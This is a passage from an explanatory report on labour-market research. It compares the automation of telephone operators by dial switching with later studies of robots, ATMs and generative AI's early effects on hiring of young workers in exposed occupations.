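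If other jobs grew because employers filled a backlog of open positions, then in the model's terms the number of tasks people could usefully do had not grown. The case would be closer to the first explanation, lower wages, than to reinstatement, the creation of new tasks. The difference matters because a backlog can run out, whereas firms can keep inventing new tasks. The wage data are too imprecise to show which happened.

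There is stronger evidence that new work can matter in the long run. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) cites research on eight decades of US job titles, which found that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But new occupations that accumulate over eighty years may not appear in time to employ the people a particular machine displaces.

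The evidence is weaker for waitresses. Restaurant work grew more than secretarial work, but the study found no sign that it had spread to new industries. Restaurants and hotels employed over 90% of food service workers in every census, although drug stores were quickly adding more. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that their industry categories may be too broad to show new kinds of restaurant work, or that restaurants may have needed more waitresses to do the usual job.

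An earlier draft of the study tried to measure employers' demand directly, using newspaper advertisements in 1,056 cities. For each city and year, it counted the newspaper issues with a page containing both "help wanted" and a particular job title. After a cutover, the count rose by roughly 20% for waitresses and for typists, but did not change for stenographers or secretaries. Typists accounted for only about a sixth of the issues counted for the three office titles, so the combined count for those titles rose by about 3%.

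The advertisements are some evidence against the idea that women were simply taking whatever jobs they could get, because an employer with a queue of applicants has little reason to advertise. They are also the only direct sign that restaurants were looking for more staff. But searching for two phrases on the same page is a rough measure, because it could match a page where a waitress was advertising for work or appeared in an unrelated article.

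### Where other jobs did not make up the loss

New demand did not appear everywhere. Feigenbaum and Gross compared different kinds of city and found that the effects of cutovers depended on how badly the Depression hit the city and how much it relied on manufacturing.

The next table shows how much the share of young women who were working changed after a cutover, in percentage points. The figures come from an earlier draft. The table divides the cities into four equal groups, first by how far retail sales per head fell in their county between 1929 and 1933, and then by the share of their workers in manufacturing in 1910.

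| Group of cities | Grouped by severity of the Depression | Grouped by manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Second quarter | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Third quarter | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Highest quarter | −2.0 | −0.6 |

The worse the Depression was, the worse young women did after a cutover. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the first and last groups. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that recovery from automation depends on overall demand in the economy. When customers are not spending, firms have little reason to find new uses for workers, so the displacement effect dominates.

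The direction of this result is believable, but its size is not. On average, dial eliminated operator jobs for only 0.66% of young women, so a two-point fall is about three times the direct loss. The 1.5-point gain in the least affected cities is just as hard to attribute to dial. Converted cities were larger and richer than the others, and may have fared differently in the Depression for reasons unrelated to telephones.

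The comparison also does not separate cutovers in bad years from those in good years. A city that converted in 1922 and suffered badly ten years later is in the bottom row with a city that converted in 1932. The study did not directly compare cities by cutover date because too few converted between 1929 and 1933 and because the timing of cutovers was closely related to the kind of city.

Morin's *The Labor Market Consequences of Technology Adoption* found a similar pattern in concrete, which firms make close to where they sell it. Cheaper electricity led concrete makers to use more electrical equipment and fewer workers. Output did not rise, so in the model's terms it did not offset the displacement. Demand for labour fell more in counties where the Depression was more severe.

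The likely explanation for manufacturing cities is that factories mostly hired men, so a city with many factories and few offices had less work for young women who would otherwise have become operators. In the most industrial quarter of cities, the estimated fall of 0.6 points is about as large as the loss of operator jobs, as it would be if hardly any of these women had found other work. But the estimate is imprecise, and the category includes textile towns such as Lawrence, where many women worked in the mills.

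Some other differences between cities had no clear effect. Employment held up about equally well whether a city had many or few electricians and car mechanics per head. Cities with a wide range of industries did no better than those that relied on a few, although they should have had more places for new jobs to appear.

### Was office work growing anyway?

Office work was expanding across the country regardless of dial service. About 20% of American women who worked outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly 50% did in 1950, an average rise of 0.6 percentage points a year. Operators' share of working young women fell by 1.51 points after a cutover, equal to about two and a half years of that growth. The two figures describe different groups of women, but they suggest that the loss was small compared with the expansion.

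The national trend alone cannot explain the results, because it affected both converted and unconverted cities. Feigenbaum and Gross add that after cutovers, secretarial work spread into industries where it had not existed locally, rather than just growing faster where it was already common. The main doubt about this evidence is that secretarial work may already have been growing faster in the cities that were about to convert.

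But subtracting the national trend does not show what would have happened without it. If offices across the country had hired nobody in the 1920s, the comparison would still have removed the national trend, but a young woman in Lawrence would have had far fewer places to apply. The study measures how well cities adjusted while employers were creating many jobs for women. Its Depression results come closest to showing what happened when employers were not.

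Among the youngest women, restaurants contributed more than offices to this expansion. In about 160 larger cities, the share of working women aged 16 to 20 who were typists, stenographers or secretaries fell by 3.4 percentage points between 1920 and 1940, while the share in restaurant work rose by 6.0 points. Among those aged 21 to 25, the secretarial share rose by 1.5 points and the restaurant share by 4.8. These figures include any effect of dial, but the changes are far too large for dial to have caused most of them.

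Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the forces in the task model are not specific to any one period, so the same adjustment could happen again. But the strength of these forces varies. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) attributed the slower growth in employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

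## Do other cases of automation show the same pattern?

Workers in other cases of automation lost out in much the same way as the operators, but total employment did not always stay steady. Economists who followed individual workers through automation found small average losses in Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany. In Denmark, they found that robots slightly raised average wages. Some groups of workers lost much more than the averages suggest. In the United States, employment fell in the areas most exposed to industrial robots.

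### How much workers lost

The Swedish study, *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022), covers the broadest range of jobs. The researchers followed 877,324 people who were working in 1985 at ages 25 to 36, and added up their earnings from 1986 to 2013. They counted an occupation as declining if it lost more than 25% of its jobs in the United States between 1984 and 2016. They preferred American figures because these separated jobs more finely (typists from secretaries, for example), and because Swedish job totals partly reflect the choices of the workers in the study. The declining occupations included office telephone operators and typists, whose numbers had grown when dial arrived.

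Over the 28 years, workers in declining occupations earned about 5% less and worked about six months less than people of the same sex, age, education, starting pay and county in other occupations. Compared only with people in similar occupations and industries, they earned about 2% less and worked about two months less. The gap in annual earnings widened during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s, much as cutovers did more harm where the Depression was worse.

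These figures could be too high if technology raised pay in the other occupations, or too low if people leaving declining jobs crowded into similar ones and held down pay there. When Edin and colleagues dropped occupation groups that included both declining and non-declining jobs, the estimated loss rose slightly, to between 3% and 6%.

*What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) measured automation in the Netherlands by how much firms spent on it. Firms tend to spend heavily in one year and little in others, so the study could compare workers at a firm that had just automated with workers at firms that did so years later. The data ran from 2000 to 2016, according to a 2020 draft, and the technology site Gizmodo reported that they covered 36,490 companies and around 5 million workers. Over five years, people who were already at a firm when it automated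 lost a total of 9% of one year's earnings, or just over a month's pay, because they worked fewer days. Their wage rates hardly changed. Benefits offset only part of the loss, according to *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the study.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) followed 720,562 manufacturing workers in Germany, aged 22 to 44 in 1994, for the next 20 years. Over that period, workers in industries that added about 26 robots per 1,000 workers earned less in total than similar workers in industries that added about six. The gap was 8.7% of one year's pay and could easily be due to chance. Among machine operators, whose work robots do most directly, it was about 41% of a year's pay.

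Humlum (2021), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, used Danish records from 1995 to 2015 to match 454 firms that bought robots with similar firms that had not. After adoption, firms' sales rose by about 20%, while their spending on production workers' wages fell by about 20%. To estimate the national effect, Humlum built an economic model in which people can change occupation at a cost, and compared Denmark with a simulated Denmark without robots. In the model, robots raised average real wages by 0.8% but lowered those of production workers in manufacturing, about 3% of all employees, by 5.4%. If nobody had been able to change occupation, these workers' wages would have been about 40% lower.

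The next table puts the losses on a common scale by dividing each by the number of years it covers.

| Study | Workers | Compared with | Period | Average loss per year, as a share of annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edin and colleagues | Swedes in declining occupations | Similar workers in other occupations | 1986–2013 | 2% to 5% |
| Bessen and colleagues | Dutch workers at firms that automated | Workers at firms that automated later | Five years, within 2000–2016 | About 2% |
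| Dauth and colleagues | German manufacturing workers in industries with many new robots | Similar workers in industries with few | 1995–2014 | 0.4%, possibly zero |
| Dauth and colleagues | German machine operators in industries with many new robots | Machine operators in industries with few | 1995–2014 | About 2% |
| Humlum | Danish production workers in manufacturing | A simulated Denmark without robots | 2019 | About 5% |

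The scale is rough because the Dutch average includes everyone at the firm, even people whose tasks did not change. Madon (2025), a study of automation and wages in Europe, cites research that found lower earnings and employment among Dutch blue-collar workers whose routine tasks were taken over by robots.

Operators who kept working moved into occupations that paid about 5.5% less than those they would otherwise have had, a loss near the top of this range. Their employment losses were much larger than those of Swedes in declining occupations, who worked only 1% to 2% less over their careers. A cutover reduced the number of operators in paid work ten years later by roughly a tenth.

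The speed of automation probably explains part of the difference. Edin et al. and Bessen et al. both found smaller losses than studies of mass layoffs usually do, and both describe the automation they studied as gradual. A declining occupation can shrink through retirement and reduced hiring. A telephone company could also rely on attrition, but only until the night of the cutover.

*Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), by the economists Braxton and Taska, helps explain why some displaced American workers never regain their old pay. Braxton and Taska used online job advertisements to measure how much the skills required in each occupation had changed, then compared people who had lost jobs in fast-changing and slow-changing occupations. They attributed 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. People who lacked the newly required skills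 moved to lower-paid occupations that still used their old ones. The study covers people who lost jobs for any reason, so it shows how technology increases the earnings lost after a job loss, not how many jobs technology eliminates.

### Older workers usually lose more

Among the operators, women over 25 lost the most. The Dutch study also found larger losses for older workers, and the earlier version reported the same for people who had been at the firm longer. Losses were larger at small firms and among people with a middle level of education.

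Humlum found that in Denmark, too, the losses fell mainly on older production workers. Younger ones lost pay in their current occupation, but they had time to move into technical and other jobs whose pay robots had raised. This evidence is less direct than the Dutch evidence because it comes from a model, not from a comparison of older and younger workers' actual earnings after robots arrived. Humlum estimated from workers' past moves that changing occupation costs older people more, and the model gave them fewer years to recover that cost.

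Sweden fits the pattern less well. Workers aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost about the same share of their earnings as those aged 25 to 36, and those aged 49 to 60 lost a smaller share, probably because most of them retired before their occupations had shrunk much. Pay relative to others in the same occupation mattered more than age. The lowest-paid third in each declining occupation lost 8% to 11% of their earnings, at least twice the average.

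That result is surprising, because simple economic theory predicts the opposite. Edin and colleagues give the example of typists who could become cashiers. The best typists are unlikely to be equally good cashiers, so they lose more by switching than the worst typists, who would probably be poor cashiers too. The theory fits the Swedish results only if finding a new job takes time, and takes longer for people who would be worse at the new job. The lowest-paid workers did spend more time unemployed. Census data can't show whether the same was true of operators, because the census did not record their individual pay until 1940.

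The German study shows that an employer can protect its existing staff. Over 20 years, workers in heavily exposed industries spent about 171 more days at their original plant than workers in less exposed industries, and about three-fifths of that extra time was in a different occupation. The effect was about twice as large in more unionized regions. Dauth and colleagues suggest that plants kept workers because dismissals were expensive in Germany and because plants with robots also had new work to offer. The study followed nobody over 44, so it does not show how the oldest workers fared.

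They also conclude that workers who had to leave their plant lost earnings. The evidence for this is weaker, because anyone who stays longer at one plant has less time to earn money elsewhere, even if nobody who leaves takes a pay cut.

Telephone companies had far fewer other jobs to offer. A cutover raised an operator's chance of having a different job in the telephone industry by only one percentage point, and operators had few independent unions to press for more.

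German plants protected their staff partly by hiring fewer young people. Reduced hiring of people who had started work after 1994 accounted for just over half of the fall in manufacturing jobs. Young people found jobs in services instead, more of them went to university, and fewer took apprenticeships. Later cohorts of young women adjusted in a similar way after a cutover.

### Total employment fell in some places and held up in others

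The best-known evidence that robots reduce employment comes from the United States, where Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local areas by how much their industries had adopted robots. According to the summary in Acemoglu et al. (2025), employment and wages fell in the more exposed areas, especially among low- and middle-skilled workers and in manufacturing and blue-collar jobs.

Dauth and colleagues applied the same method to data from 402 German areas for 1994 to 2014. For each new robot, the average area lost about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, roughly half the American loss, and gained about 2.0 jobs elsewhere. Growth in services more than made up for the manufacturing loss.

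But the margins of error are wide. With the wider of the study's two margins, the effect on total employment ranges from a loss of about 4.0 jobs per robot to a gain of about 4.6. The result is therefore consistent with no recovery, as is the operator study's estimate for young women's employment.

Germany may have done better partly because it exports so many cars and could sell more when they became cheaper to make. The gains came mainly from robots in car making, and most of the new jobs were in services that firms buy from other firms, such as information technology, cleaning and security. Institutions such as unions may also have helped. In regions with low union membership, the loss of manufacturing jobs was about three times as large as in regions with high membership, although neither estimate is precise.

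Growth at firms that automate can hide a wider loss of jobs. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) found in *Firm-Level Automation* that Dutch firms that automated grew faster than those that did not, although their hiring slowed markedly around the time they automated. Danish firms with robots also raised their total spending on wages. But Acemoglu et al. point out that such firms may take business from rivals, which then cut jobs. If a firm with robots hires 50 people while its competitors dismiss 80, a study of that firm alone would find that robots create jobs, even though total employment fell by 30.

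The telephone companies had few local rivals, so this problem hardly arises for operators. Studying whole cities also captures any jobs that dial service created or destroyed at other employers nearby. But like the studies of robots, the operator study cannot measure effects that every place shared.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

People who expect AI to do little harm to workers often point to automated teller machines (ATMs) instead of telephone operators. ATMs became widespread in the United States in the 1980s, and many people expected them to replace bank tellers. But the number of tellers stayed broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, according to *Vanguard Chief Economist* (Schickling, 2026), an opinion piece by the chief economist of the investment firm Vanguard. With ATMs, each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them.

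Suppose a bank has 100 branches with 20 tellers each, and cash machines reduce the number needed per branch to 15. If the savings lead the bank to open 34 more branches, it still employs about 2,000 tellers. Cash machines may not have been the only reason American banks opened more branches, since lawmakers were also relaxing limits on where banks could open them.

Teller numbers then fell as customers moved to mobile banking, which made most branch visits unnecessary and left banks with little reason to open more branches. Schickling reports that the share of customers who mainly used branches fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025.

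The difference between automating a task and automating a whole job can be put as a formula. If a machine takes over a share *s* of the work needed for each unit of output, employment stays the same only if output grows by

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

| Share of the work that the machine takes | Growth in output needed to keep all the jobs |
|---|---|
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 67% | 200% |
| 80% | 400% |
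| 100% | No amount is enough |

When a machine takes over a quarter of the work, lower prices or ordinary growth might plausibly raise output enough to keep employment steady, but when it takes over two-thirds, output has to triple.

Dial automated only the connecting of local calls, but that was most of a local operator's job. Full conversion eliminated about two-thirds of an exchange's operator jobs, so the number of calls would have had to triple to save them all. Calls did not increase nearly that much, and customers usually paid more after a cutover, so they had no new reason to make more calls. For a young woman in a converted city, dial was therefore much closer to mobile banking than to the cash machine. Schickling treats switchboard operators as an exception because their occupation consisted of a very narrow set of activities.

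National employment of operators looks more like that of bank tellers, since both held up for decades before collapsing. In 2005, a teller would have found the previous 25 years of employment figures reassuring.

The teller totals also cannot show whether cash machines harmed individual tellers. Testing that would require following them, as Feigenbaum and Gross followed operators.

The Swedish study partly tests whether automating a whole job does more harm. Edin and colleagues separately identified occupations in which a known technology had replaced all or nearly all of the tasks. Workers in these occupations lost about 5% to 7% of their earnings, compared with 2% to 5% in declining occupations generally. When they used an automated web search to identify replaced occupations instead, the estimated loss was only 1% to 3%, and less certain. Workers seem to lose somewhat more when a machine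 replaces their whole occupation, but even then most Swedes recovered most of their earnings, in a country that spends heavily on retraining.

### Typical case or unusually good data?

Feigenbaum and Gross chose to study telephone operators partly because the case is easy to measure. Dial automated one known task in one occupation, and it started on a known date in each city. Researchers studying robots have to estimate much of this. Dauth and colleagues had no count of robots for each German area, so they divided each industry's national total among areas according to where its workers were. An area with many car workers counts as exposed even if its own factories bought no robots. In their main analysis, Edin and colleagues inferred technological change from shrinking occupations instead of observing it.

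The data on operators are much worse than Swedish records at showing how automation harmed workers. The Swedish records give each person's earnings in every year for almost three decades, and the US census has nothing comparable. The operator data therefore give unusually clear evidence of which jobs a machine eliminated and when, but fairly crude evidence about the lives of the women who held them.

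The operator case is unusual for the same reasons it is easy to measure. Feigenbaum and Gross write that technology rarely displaces a major occupation abruptly. In most of the other cases, machines spread gradually and took over only part of the work, so there is no single date from which to measure the effects. Writers may cite operators so often because slower, more ordinary automation rarely produces such a clear story.

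Some unusual features of the telephone case, such as the overnight cutover and the operators' specialised skills, made the harm greater than usual, while others, such as high turnover and the growth of office and restaurant work, made it smaller. In an occupation where people stay for decades, slower automation could still displace more of the existing staff than dial switching did.

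## Has AI affected jobs in the same way so far?

Since late 2022, American employers have hired fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI, much as young women lost openings after a cutover to dial service. Experienced workers in these occupations have largely kept their jobs and, unlike the operators already employed at a cutover, have not so far suffered measurable losses. Economists still disagree about how much of the change AI caused.

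### What AI exposure measures

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI can do or is already doing. Researchers need this estimate because there is no single date when AI replaces a worker's tasks. Feigenbaum and Gross could find the date a city's telephone exchange switched to dial, but nobody records when an accounts department starts using a chatbot, and firms rarely hand over a whole job at once.

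Most measures start from a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Some rate what AI could do, such as a widely used set of scores that comes from asking GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to judge how far language models could take over each task. Others record what people use AI for. The AI company Anthropic publishes the share of conversations with its Claude models that relate to each task, and separates uses that replace a person's work from uses that help someone do it.

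Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, use a measure that combines the two approaches. It gives full weight to the time workers in an occupation spend on tasks that people hand over to AI, half weight to time on tasks people do with its help, and none to the rest. A clerk who spends 20% of the day on the first kind of task and 30% on the second has an exposure of 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35.

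Exposure scores can help researchers decide where to look for an effect, but a high score does not mean that an occupation is shrinking, since AI might make its services cheap enough to raise demand for them.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known American evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs other firms' payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, divides them into five groups, and compares employment in each group since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

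Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has kept widening.

Older workers had no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Employment rose by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations, so the payroll data contain no sign of widespread job losses.

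Young workers' employment fell behind because firms hired fewer of them. Fewer people overall resigned or were dismissed, and among the young, departures fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. Base pay changed little, although the data exclude bonuses, overtime and shares.

Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to replace work. In occupations where people mostly used it as a helper, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues included both kinds of use in one calculation, the link between replacement and falling employment was strongest at ages 22 to 25 and had almost disappeared by age 50.

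The 19% figure compares young people's employment in exposed occupations with their employment in other occupations, so it is not the share of young people whom AI has put out of work. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and ten move from the first group to the second. The groups now have 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 18%, but everyone still has a job. In the ADP sample, about 57 of every 100 young workers were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. For every 100 young workers in the sample, those groups lost about six jobs and the others gained about four, so growth elsewhere made up roughly two-thirds of the loss. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by 1.9%, while employment in every older age group grew.

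### Was AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. The main reason for caution is that employment in exposed and unexposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, when office work could continue from home. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed group rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed group. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain by late 2022, but the remaining 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal.

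Rising interest rates are another possible explanation for the fall in hiring in occupations exposed to AI. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. According to two papers cited by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, hiring in these occupations began to fall between those two events. SIEPR also notes that AI models could do very little in 2022.

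Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied that February in a follow-up note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. But they conceded part of the point about timing. When they allowed for anything that affected all of a firm's staff equally in a given month, the fall in employment among exposed young workers became significant only in 2024. They concluded that other causes probably explained at least part of the earlier falls. A later start fits AI better, because by then the tools were more capable and more firms were using them.

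The August 2026 version of the payroll study tests several explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while holding other characteristics constant. The table shows the results for workers aged 22 to 25, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Characteristic held constant | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | Plausible range |
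|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Amount of remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Holding education constant makes the most difference to the estimates, and the change is hard to interpret. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller estimates are closer to the truth. But if AI is best at the written, standardised knowledge that people learn at college, holding education constant removes part of AI's effect. The data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because no more than 35% of workers hold degrees in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

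Researchers still dispute how much remote work explains the link between AI and junior hiring. Remote work is common in the same occupations as AI, and it may make employers less willing to hire beginners, who learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues. Research using online professional profiles and job advertisements found that the link was much weaker after controlling for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did a similar calculation with payroll data and found that the link remained. They also found a gap in occupations that people cannot do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists.

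National figures from the Census Bureau's large annual household survey show a smaller gap than ADP's data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and the true difference could be zero. ADP's figure for the same period was 13.2 points. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ most in education, health care and public administration. A change in how the Bureau weights its survey accounts for some of the difference. But ADP's clients are also larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

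Official employment records show a similar decline to ADP's, though. Meng and Chen report that Tucker, in a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, found that employment at ages 22 to 24 fell 12.4% in exposed industries, and that interest rates might explain up to a quarter of the fall. They also report similar relative declines for young workers around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI. A weak job market may hit young people in these occupations harder whatever the technology.

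### Firms that adopt AI and firms that do not

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) examines whether the employers that cut junior hiring are the ones using AI, which comparing occupations cannot show. It uses LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms, and counts a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

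The May 2026 version reports that junior employment at adopters and other firms followed similar paths from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters by about 9% relative to other firms after six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. The junior decline was concentrated in exposed occupations, and tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' job advertisements for junior staff. As in the payroll data, the cause was slower hiring. Juniors at adopters became less likely to leave, relative to juniors at other firms.

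Adopters have 16% of the jobs in the data. If they employ an average share of juniors, a 9% fall in their junior jobs equals about 1.4% of all junior jobs in the data. Many firms use AI without advertising for a specialist, and the study counts them as non-adopters, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

Junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, oddly soon after ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon, since not hiring someone is cheaper than dismissing them later. Telephone companies made a similar calculation before a cutover, but they knew the date and how many operators they would need, while firms in 2023 were guessing. If those firms overestimated how much work AI would take over, junior hiring could recover.

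Danish evidence suggests the opposite. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of each worker's earnings and hours, then used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with similar non-users before and after November 2022.

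Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot use had made no detectable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they already did before chatbots existed.

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. Changes in hiring and departures did not differ between the two groups either. This is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause, because the comparison separates firms that use AI from those that only employ people in exposed occupations.

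The Danish and American results may conflict less than they appear to. An employer that encourages staff to use a chatbot has done much less than one that recruits someone to rebuild its processes around AI. The Danish records also end in December 2024, about when the payroll study's stricter estimates began to show an effect. And if firms cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, whether or not they had adopted it, comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this possibility. Swedish results fall somewhere between the two. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Storm, Different Boats* that the age mix within employers shifted after generative AI arrived, but total demand for labour did not fall.

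The Danish survey also offers an early look at reinstatement. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks where the employer did not promote AI, and about 17% had where it did. Some teachers now check homework for AI-written answers, and some lawyers write rules for using AI. These tasks have gone to people who already had jobs, whereas new secretarial work after a cutover employed women whom the telephone company had not hired.

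### How much the null results can rule out

Several American studies have found no clear fall in employment in occupations exposed to AI. Meng and Chen asked how large a fall these studies would have missed. As a benchmark, they used the fall that would occur if employers cut jobs to match every hour AI saves.

Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. The time saved therefore equaled roughly 36% of the time spent using AI. In an occupation whose workers use AI for 10% of their hours, the saving is about 3.6% of hours, so the benchmark is a 3.6% fall in employment.

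Meng and Chen re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, using a monthly government survey of households. Their result, as revised in November 2026, does not rule out a fall of up to about 3.9% in that occupation. A second comparison does not rule out a fall of up to about 4.5%. Both limits are above the 3.5% benchmark, so employers may have converted all the saved time into job cuts.

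That is not evidence that they did. The calculation assumes that employment responds to AI in the same way in every occupation and that hours of use rise in proportion to exposure, and Meng and Chen chose some of their methods after seeing results. Still, the calculation means that a null result from this period is weak evidence about what would happen if people used AI for half their working hours. The estimate for young women after cutovers had the same weakness, since its margin of error included the loss of every operator job.

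### Men and women

Operators were almost all women, and American women are again more likely than men to work in exposed occupations. In October 2026 the Pew Research Center published estimates of how employment had changed for each extra point on an exposure scale that ran from 0 to 3.5. It compared 2017–2019 with January 2023 to June 2026 across 480 occupations. Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, reported these figures:

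| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Four-year degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |
| All | +6.3% | +0.2% |

Neither figure for graduates is statistically significant. Women without degrees often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives, while men without degrees are more often drivers or builders. Few of those men hold highly exposed jobs, so the large gains in the first column apply to a small group.

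Pew's estimates do not show that AI caused the differences. They start before the pandemic, so they include everything that has happened to receptionists and builders since 2019. The ADP data also suggest another explanation, at least for the young. Fortune (2026) reported in July that young women's employment had grown more slowly than young men's by about the same amount at every level of exposure. If AI were the cause, the gap should be larger in the most exposed jobs.

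Few operators had been to college, so education may matter more than sex when comparing them with workers exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs extends to workers aged up to 30, so experience may protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

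Counting the layoffs that employers attribute to AI would be a poor way to measure its effect, because employers may not give the real reason. A firm that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to blame new technology, while another may keep quiet about AI to avoid upsetting its staff. The count would also miss the people firms never hired, who account for most of the change in both American studies.

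Researchers can use unemployment benefit claims to compare exposed and unexposed workers without asking employers for a reason, which avoids the first problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Hyman and others at the California Policy Lab, which found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed, college-educated workers in California. But graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim benefits, so claims mostly miss jobs that were never created. Science News seems to have made the opposite mistake in 1932, when it counted such jobs as people out of work.

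Whether AI leads to layoffs or to reduced hiring may depend on its price. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026), published in October, simulates a job market in which 300 human workers and AI systems apply for the same jobs at 25 firms. A firm replaces an employee if the wages it would save over 12 periods exceed the cost of dismissal, which is two periods' wages. When AI costs 70% of the wage, the firm saves 3.6 periods' wages (12 × 0.3), so it dismisses the employee. When AI costs 90% of the wage, the firm saves only 1.2 periods' wages, so it does not.

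| Cost of AI as a share of the wage | Dismissals per run | Fall in number of people employed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22 | 12.2 |
| 80% | 22 | 20.9 |
| 90% | 0 | 22.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 27.7 |

At 70%, layoffs account for 7.2 of the 12.2 lost jobs and reduced hiring for the other 5.0. At equal cost, the total loss is larger and comes entirely from reduced hiring. Cheap AI lets firms expand, which also creates openings for people. Expensive AI doesn't lead to as much expansion, but it still fills many of the existing vacancies because it applies for more of them. These results come from a model with invented numbers and fixed wages, not from data on a real labour market, but they show that a lack of layoffs doesn't necessarily mean AI is doing little harm.

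### Operators and AI compared

| | Telephone operators | AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| How jobs disappeared | Mostly reduced hiring, with some layoffs at the cutover | Mostly reduced hiring, while fewer people left their jobs |
| People already in the work | More likely to be out of work or in a lower-paid occupation ten years later | No comparable loss among experienced workers |
| Young people | Far fewer openings, but about as many in work | Fewer jobs in exposed occupations, and total employment slightly lower |
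| Pay | Lower-paid occupations for incumbents and the youngest | Little change in base pay |
| When researchers measured it | Up to ten years later | Two to four years after ChatGPT, with the gap still widening |

AI has so far resembled operator automation most closely in its effect on hiring. In both cases, firms protected experienced staff and hired fewer beginners. But since 2022, American firms in general have hired and dismissed fewer people, so young people rejected by one employer have fewer others to try, as in the Depression.

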